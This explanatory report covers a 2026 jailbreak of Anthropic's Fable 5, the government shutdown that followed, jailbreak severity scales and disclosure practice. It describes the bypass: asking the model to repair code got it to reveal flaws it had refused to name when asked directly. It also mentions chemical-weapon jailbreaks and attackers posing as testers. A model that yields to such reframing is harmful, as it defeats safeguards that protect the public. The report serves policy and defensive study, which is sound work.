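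These descriptions may all refer to the same kind of code. One way to test a repair is to trigger the flaw in the old version of a program and check that the same input no longer triggers it in the new one. A script that does this helps a defender check the repair, but it also shows an attacker how to trigger the flaw. The script is still far from a usable attack, because an attacker usually needs a flaw that the victim has not yet repaired, in software the victim runs, and often has to combine several flaws. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it list the security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

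The technique could still help an attacker. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker looking for flaws can ask the model to fix the code.

How much the bypass matters depends on what an attacker could have done without Fable 5. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also lists eight models that could produce the one proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in Anthropic's range. On the examples in the report, the bypass gave an attacker no advantage over using other models.

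This shows that the flaws in those examples were easy to find, but it is weaker evidence about the technique itself. The government was worried about flaws that are hard to find, because Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The bypass would have been serious if asking for repairs had also revealed flaws that only Mythos could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it did not report testing the technique on harder code.

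### The government's case

Officials had reason to take the report seriously. It came from a company that had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal. Anthropic had also held back an earlier Mythos model in April because of what hackers might do with it, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb's. One of them told Politico they were baffled that he would not take the system down to deal with a known vulnerability. By their account, he asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

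On the first day nobody could be sure how far the vulnerability extended, and a pause of a few days would have done little harm compared with a serious attack. This is a good argument for pausing briefly while somebody tested the technique on harder code. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which the order also covered, because that model had fewer safeguards to bypass and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a possible reason, citing a person familiar with the matter who said the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If so, the public argument about the jailbreak covered only part of the government's motive.

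The government also did not restrict other companies' models. An administration official told Axios that those models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That is a coherent reason to watch Anthropic's model more closely than GPT-5.5, but a result that GPT-5.5 could match is not evidence that Anthropic's model poses a special danger.

### Anthropic's case and the experts' objections

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, that the flaws found in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no frontier developer could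 release anything new. The company had also put the model through government testing before the launch and says it received explicit approval to release it.

Part of the trouble came from Anthropic's caution. According to Anthropic, the repaired code fell within Fable 5's wide safety margin, which blocks requests that are probably harmless. A developer with looser safeguards would have let the model review the code when first asked, and nobody would have reported a jailbreak. A wide margin therefore produces more bypasses that look alarming but do little harm. However, Anthropic had advertised these safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied, and a simple change of request got past them within days, so it is reasonable to ask whether other methods could too.

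Moussouris disputes that the researchers bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she considers help with this work the most valuable thing an AI model can give them. She argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence. But the technique does fit the definition of a jailbreak, because Fable 5 had refused to look for the same flaws when asked directly. She really disagrees with Anthropic's decision to withhold such help, and there she has the stronger argument, at least for flaws that weaker models find just as easily.

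Anthropic picked Moussouris to review the report, which is some reason to be cautious about her account, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", although she sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. None of this changes what she reported about the tests, and Anthropic's later account of them largely agrees with hers.

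Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. It had just over 40 signatures on the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a researcher at Nvidia. They wrote that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, and that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help finding and repairing flaws.

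Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed the letter, so the letter does not confirm her account of the report. The signatories could judge from their own work what other models can do, and Anthropic's comparison later supported their judgment.

### Ninety minutes or hours of begging

Nearly everyone who described the 12 June calls did so anonymously and had an interest in how the story was told. Their accounts differ on several points.

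| Point | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government knew about the launch, did not object and gave its approval |
| First contact on 12 June | Officials spoke with the company for hours from early Friday | Officials first asked for Amodei around noon and set a deadline in a call at 1 pm |
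| What officials wanted | A voluntary withdrawal and cooperation on a fix, after "begging them for hours" | Both models offline within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| Anthropic's answer | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company never refused to resolve the issue |

Officials also said they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false".

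The accounts of the deadline are partly compatible. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30, but Lutnick's letter did not arrive until 5:21. Officials could have spent the time in between urging Amodei to give way, and Anthropic could still truthfully complain that the conversation had begun with an ultimatum. The claim that talks started early on Friday is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's version.

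In other accounts, including one by Gizmodo, the 90 minutes began with the letter. Anthropic would then have missed the deadline by about three hours, and nobody has accused it of that. The 90 minutes therefore more likely began with the earlier call.

The question matters because Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort. If officials offered a voluntary pause and Amodei declined, the government had tried a milder step first. If officials opened with a demand to take down both models and withheld the evidence, Anthropic had no real chance to fix the problem.

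### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use one to confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced computer chips to China.

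According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a customer in Paris, an Indian engineer in Texas on a work visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It exempted American citizens and permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them in real time. Because a mistake could bring criminal and civil penalties, the company cut off all users.

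Lutnick seems to have intended the shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him that night after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Export law does not regulate what a company sells to American citizens at home, but the nationality rule cut them off too, because Anthropic could not comply without taking the models offline for everyone.

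Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies, which an export control expert said Commerce had never used before. Neither stated ground had much to do with software flaws. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the military-intelligence rule odd because the rule targets a defined set of countries, while the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not identify any military use that the models enabled.

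It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export at all. A customer sends a prompt and receives text, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule already exempts compiled software, even though an expert can, with considerable effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

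In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He suggests that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, which was the point the two sides disputed. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access because the controls had not traditionally covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

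### Who judged the danger, and by what standard

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. An ordinary export licence application would also have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

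Other officials had said that the NSA checked Amazon's findings and that the government ran its own tests. If this work began after Jassy's call, the testers had about a day before the letter went out. They may have found something that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models missed. But the letter gave Anthropic no technical details, so the company could not check the government's reasoning or correct it.

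The letter also did not name any test that Anthropic had to pass. It imposed the licence requirement "until further notice" and explained how to apply for a licence. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that no current developer can meet. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, what criteria would lead Commerce to lift the requirement and who would decide. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export limits on AI may be justified, also objected to the lack of clear rules and consistent standards.

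### The retrained classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the first weekend, and they met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company at first wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one.

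On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would block new techniques. The classifier also increased false positives on ordinary coding and debugging.

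Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defensive work. Her prediction about defensive work came true. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and now get a weaker model for routine defensive work.

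The first half was wrong about the technique but arguably right about the flaws. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same result. The new classifier adds protection only where Fable 5 would find something that Opus 4.8 misses.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the emergency recall of a model that the old safeguards protected, and with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the company's first changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this vulnerability fixed. If so, its view of the overall risk was closer to Anthropic's than the order suggests.

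### What Anthropic promised

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to three commitments from Anthropic (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement describes the commitments more specifically.

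- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, designated agencies get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers.
- When somebody finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic investigates quickly, notifies the government and shares its new safeguards for independent testing. Officials also see its reports on misuse before publication.
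- Anthropic sets up teams for joint research and provides computing power for government testing.
- It works with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

None of these promises directly addresses the stated reason for the order. The government had worried about foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide without announcing any nationality checks. Lutnick wrote only that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

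Commerce also kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter sets no criteria for reinstatement and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers, who had lost the service without warning, received no protection against losing it again.

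### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". A week later the model was still not available to the public, and OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with officials. According to a source quoted by Axios, OpenAI did not know what was happening in Anthropic's talks, so it could not learn from them what the government would accept.

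An executive order Trump signed on 2 June makes such cooperation voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers now understood that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they ignored the process in the executive order.

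## How jailbreaks are rated and reported

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued about how serious Amazon's finding was, without an agreed scale for measuring it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed an industry framework for rating jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return on 30 June. A draft followed within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, says the framework is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks when users get past a model's restrictions. But a developer can only rate the jailbreaks it hears about, and most leading developers gave outsiders no proper way to report one.

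### Four axes and a minimum level

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
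|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Highest for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack | Higher when the model does more of the work |
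| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Full score if it is public or as good as public; zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain depends on what the output is worth to someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at using language models. A technique could therefore take great skill with prompts to reproduce and still give experts something valuable. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to sort the good answers from the bad is supplying the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

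The assessor then adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Adding may seem odd on an exponential scale, but it makes sense if the overall risk *R* is roughly a product of four factors, one for each axis. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log R=\log G+\log B+\log E+\log D$$

On this reading, each score is the logarithm of a factor, so a score of zero means a small factor rather than no risk. Capability gain therefore needs a separate rule. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and public it is.

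Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low one on another. A modest technique that anyone can copy from social media may reach the same level as a powerful one known to a single research team. The two might do similar damage overall, but they call for different responses, so the four scores are more useful than the total.

An assessor cannot lower the initial level but may raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the real risk. Anthropic gives three examples. The jailbreak may have produced a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit an ability so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may become much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

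Nobody may lower the level that the formula gives. This rule is sensible when a developer is rating a jailbreak of its own model, because the developer has an obvious motive to play it down. But overrating also does harm, as the June shutdown showed, and an assessor who thinks the level is too high can only go back and question the scores.

### Log4Shell at two dates

The draft's appendix illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone using a jailbroken model to find it at different times.

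Two of the three hypothetical cases are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak gives the attacker something that nobody else has, so it is rated as more severe. In the third case, the model finds the same flaw today. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and its rating drops to CJS-0, although the model has done essentially the same thing.

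The minimum level does not prevent this drop. It presumably limits an assessor's discretion only within a single assessment, and a later assessment starts again with new scores.

An assessor would learn little about a technique from a CJS-0 rating based on Log4Shell alone. A model able to find that flaw without having read about it might also find flaws nobody has discovered, and a jailbreak that unlocked this ability would be serious at any time. The assessor therefore has to try the technique on hard problems as well as famous ones.

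### Amazon's finding on the scale

The same difficulty arises with Amazon's finding that Fable 5 revealed flaws in code when asked to repair it. A rater can work through the four axes and still not settle on numbers.

The capability gain was zero or near zero for the examples in Amazon's report, because weaker models could find the same flaws. The Log4Shell illustration counts other models as part of the baseline. A gain of zero would end the scoring at CJS-0. The score would be high if the technique also revealed flaws that no other available model could find, but neither side has published a test on harder code.

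The technique rates above zero for breadth because it worked on several flaws, but probably well below the maximum because it unlocked mainly one kind of task.

Ease of weaponization is harder to judge. Asking for a repair takes no special skill with language models, which suggests a high score, but the researchers needed several manual steps just to get test scripts, which suggests a lower one.

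The score for discoverability would have changed during June. Amazon reported the technique privately, and a technique known only to the trusted party that reported it scores zero. But the researchers had found it in only a few days by changing their request, so it was arguably public in effect from the start. It was clearly public once the press had described it.

Officials might also have had grounds for raising the level. Anthropic gives the lack of a near-term fix as one example of such grounds, and Moussouris doubted that a meaningful fix was possible. That argument weakened once Anthropic retrained its classifier.

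### Other scales

Four days before Anthropic's announcement, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommended four axes, three of which largely match Anthropic's: universality (breadth), unlocks (how dangerous the material is and whether people could get it elsewhere) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, which would be a useful addition because much of the harm in recorded cyber misuse came from models working through many steps. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would score highly on depth because they kept working throughout long tasks.

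CNAS also wants the government to do the rating. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, and decide when the public could learn of it. They would also meet model providers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Responses would escalate with severity, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Under this process, officials would have compared Fable 5 with other models before deciding what to do.

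In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it resembles the standard system for rating software flaws and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes, so the clearest change is who is proposing the scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members. If all six adopted the scale, a government could compare a jailbreak of Gemini with one of Claude. The list does not include DeepSeek or SpaceXAI, whose Grok was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's test.

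The standard system for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, how hard it is to exploit, and how much it could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Log4Shell flaw scored 10 in 2021 and still does, because the base score describes the flaw itself. Security teams use other systems for factors that change over time or differ between organisations. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a series of questions to help an organisation decide how urgently to act.

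The CJS scale combines into one number several things that the software systems keep separate. A jailbreak's level may change because of better tools elsewhere, publicity, or a discovery about what the technique can do. Anyone using the level needs to know when it was assigned and the scores behind it.

CVSS itself would suit many jailbreaks poorly, because a model that explains how to make a poison has not leaked data, corrupted a file or gone offline. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* makes this point about harmful outputs in general, and recommends that each organisation build a severity scale around the worst outcomes for its own product and users. Such a scale would work for a single company's bug bounty, but it would not give a government and a developer the common measure they lacked in June.

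0DIN, a bug bounty programme that Mozilla started for AI models, rates the answers a jailbreak produces. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes five standard test cases, each from a different category of risk, and a rubric that gives higher scores to accurate and detailed answers. Fixed tests make techniques easier to compare. However, a complete answer can score well even if the same information is in a library book, whereas Anthropic's scale would rate that answer as providing no capability gain.

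0DIN does have a rough baseline of another kind, which is that a technique must work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because 0DIN found that these break their own content rules too easily. This avoids rewarding trivial discoveries, but it also means that a jailbreak that works only on Grok earns no score, even though Grok 4.5 was a flagship model that could help an attacker.

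### Self-grading, moving baselines and biology

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome the CJS scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI. They point out that developers advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a severe jailbreak damages a developer's reputation. FAR.AI tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, but it still finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them.

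A minimum level does little about this, because a developer that wants a low rating can choose low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would publish how often it did so. Government graders would avoid the commercial conflict of interest but could have others. In June, for example, the administration was judging Anthropic's model while fighting the company in court.

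The baseline for severity also moves, so a jailbreak's rating can fall without anyone fixing it if another company releases a model that is just as capable and easier to misuse. UK AISI found open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that unlocks a unique ability today may rate CJS-0 within a year. The lower rating is reasonable as a measure of how much a fix would achieve, since attackers could turn to the other model. But ratings would be a misleading record of how dangerous AI has become, because they could keep falling while attackers got more and more help.

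The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Extending it to biology would take more than new examples. The top score for capability gain goes to output that matches or greatly accelerates experts, but developers built their biological safeguards largely to stop novices from making known weapons. Biology also has no equivalent of running a scanner on the same code to see whether it finds the same flaw. Even the randomised trial with novices could not measure the models' effect precisely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want scales for other catastrophic risks, and mention BioTIER, an existing biosecurity standard, as a possible starting point.

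### What an outsider can do with a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher with no connection to any developer finds a technique that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Posting it online would let criminals use it before the developer could respond. The researcher's other options depend heavily on the developer and the subject of the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the following arrangements in August 2026.

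| Developer | Way to report a jailbreak | Terms or stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement that covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Programme open to anyone, for Fable 5 only | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
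| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Excludes "model issues" from its bug bounty |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Excludes jailbreaks and problems with model content |

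Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's quick response to Amazon's technique supports their claim, although people can still find other techniques. Even if a fix takes years, the developer has reason to accept reports, if only to watch for attempts to exploit the weaknesses people find.

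They also tried Google's alternatives. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. The legal complaints form includes a question about why the content is unlawful in the user's country and a warning that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. Neither option has a place to describe a method that works on many requests, which is what the company would need to know.

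Emailing SpaceXAI produced even less. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak. The report included screenshots of harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Someone may still have read the report, and the company may have blocked the technique without saying so. But the following July, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for chemical weapons, at an average cost that many hobbyists could afford.

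Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the summer 2026 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies. In its risk assessment category, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Readers can't learn much about reporting from such broad grades, since Google got the same mark as Anthropic despite having no programme for jailbreaks.

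### What the confidentiality terms prevent

A bug bounty gives a researcher somewhere to report a jailbreak and perhaps some money, but the confidentiality agreement can last indefinitely. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose them elsewhere "without express consent". OpenAI's terms are about as broad. Under either company's terms, a researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model might not be allowed to warn the competitor. Researchers also have little recourse under these agreements if they think the company has underrated a finding, because the company grades it privately and nobody outside can examine the case.

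Some secrecy is reasonable because a technique is most useful to criminals before the developer fixes it. Secrecy is harder to justify for jailbreaks the developer has already fixed. The same technique may still work on other models, as a jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 did on DeepSeek's next model. A developer could cite this as a reason for secrecy, but the people responsible for those other models need to know about the technique, and an agreement that discourages the researcher from telling them makes the problem worse.

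Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open cybersecurity programme to pressure after the June shutdown, when the company badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. It faced no similar crisis over biology. They are probably right about the timing, but some of the contrast could be justified because a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbreak has revealed, whereas instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. That justifies keeping the instructions secret, but it does not justify concealing that someone obtained them.

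Strict terms may also drive people away. Moussouris, who helped make coordinated disclosure the norm in software, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Users of the forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5, and one wrote that the bounty was within their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments cannot show how many capable researchers stay away. Those who do can keep quiet, publish on social media or, as Anthropic has warned, sell what they know on a black market.

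### Legal risk on both sides

A researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon has to ask it for that help. This breaks the developer's usage policy, and the requests may at first look just like an attacker's. In ordinary software security, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the company's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the promises cover.

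A developer could extend its safe harbour to jailbreaks, but it would have to decide who qualifies. If anyone could claim protection, criminals would describe themselves as researchers, just as the espionage group of 2025 told Claude that it was testing a client's defences. Checking identities beforehand would help, but it would exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident and want to report it. A promise to protect anyone who reports a jailbreak quickly and doesn't spread the output would be more useful to them.

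Companies may have legal worries of their own. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a detailed report in the company's files could help prove that it knew of a danger. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this might discourage developers from documenting the risks of their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it may also discourage them from answering reports of jailbreaks. As evidence that companies worry about liability, the two note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI retreated from its support after public criticism.

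This is fairly weak evidence about why emails go unanswered, since understaffing would explain the silence just as well. OpenAI is one of only two developers that they credit with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, so an interest in limiting liability evidently did not stop it from accepting reports. Ignoring a report may not protect a company either, because an automated reply is evidence that the report arrived, and a jury might think worse of a company that did nothing than of one that tried to fix the problem.

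### Embargoes and a clearinghouse

The proposed remedies come largely from software security. Under the older norms of coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw and keeps it secret for an embargo period of a few months while the company repairs it. The researcher can still tell other affected companies privately during the embargo, and can publish afterwards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to adopt something similar immediately. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. The agreements would also let researchers report to governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their grading rubrics, keep their programmes open all year instead of for a month or two, and regularly exchange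 data on jailbreaks.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a channel for that exchange. *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement they signed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks. Outsiders don't know how much the companies use the channel, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish this. The channel also doesn't solve the problem of getting the first report to a company, because members can't pass on a researcher's finding they never received.

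In the longer term they propose an independent clearinghouse, so that a researcher would need to report a jailbreak only once. The clearinghouse would

1. check the identities of the people submitting reports;
2. grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists;
3. tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo;
4. help the researcher publish afterwards, pay a bounty from a fund that the developers contribute to, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

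The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has received reports of software flaws since 1988. It brings the affected companies together, coordinates the embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. No single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. As a first step towards this for AI, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, open-source software that researchers at six American universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI models directly into CERT/CC's process, so researchers no longer have to wait for a new institution. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and it works only if developers respond. A company that ignores its own safety inbox may also ignore CERT/CC, even though CERT/CC publishes advisories.

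An embargo of a few weeks may be enough for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can update the model's safeguards for everyone at once. A software company has to wait for customers to install a repair. But the updated safeguards may stop only the reported technique and some close variants, which makes it harder to say when publication is safe. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded never receive the update.

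### Whether wider sharing helps attackers

The main argument against these proposals is that every additional person who knows a jailbreak might leak it. A clearinghouse would attract spies and criminals because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models. Even a general description might save an attacker a lot of searching. In FAR.AI's test, an experienced red-teamer choosing the combinations found universal jailbreaks of Grok about twelve times as often as random search did.

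But keeping a jailbreak from other developers is also risky, because attackers may find it themselves. Suppose it works on six companies' models, attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering it independently, and each company that knows about it has a 0.5% chance each month of leaking it. The following figures give the probability that attackers get the technique while at least one model is still vulnerable.

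| Who knows, and what they do | Chance that attackers obtain it in time |
|---|---|
| All six companies know, and all fix it within two months | 15% |
| One company knows, and the others stay vulnerable for a year | 49% |
| All six know, but at least one stays vulnerable for a year | 62% |

The monthly chances are invented, and the last row assumes that all six companies keep the details on file for the whole year. The example also leaves out the risk of a leak from the clearinghouse. Even so, it shows that telling a developer that can fix its model quickly is worth a small risk of leaks, while sending working prompts to one that does nothing only adds to the danger. A clearinghouse could send such a company a general warning first, and the full technique once the company had assigned someone to fix the problem.

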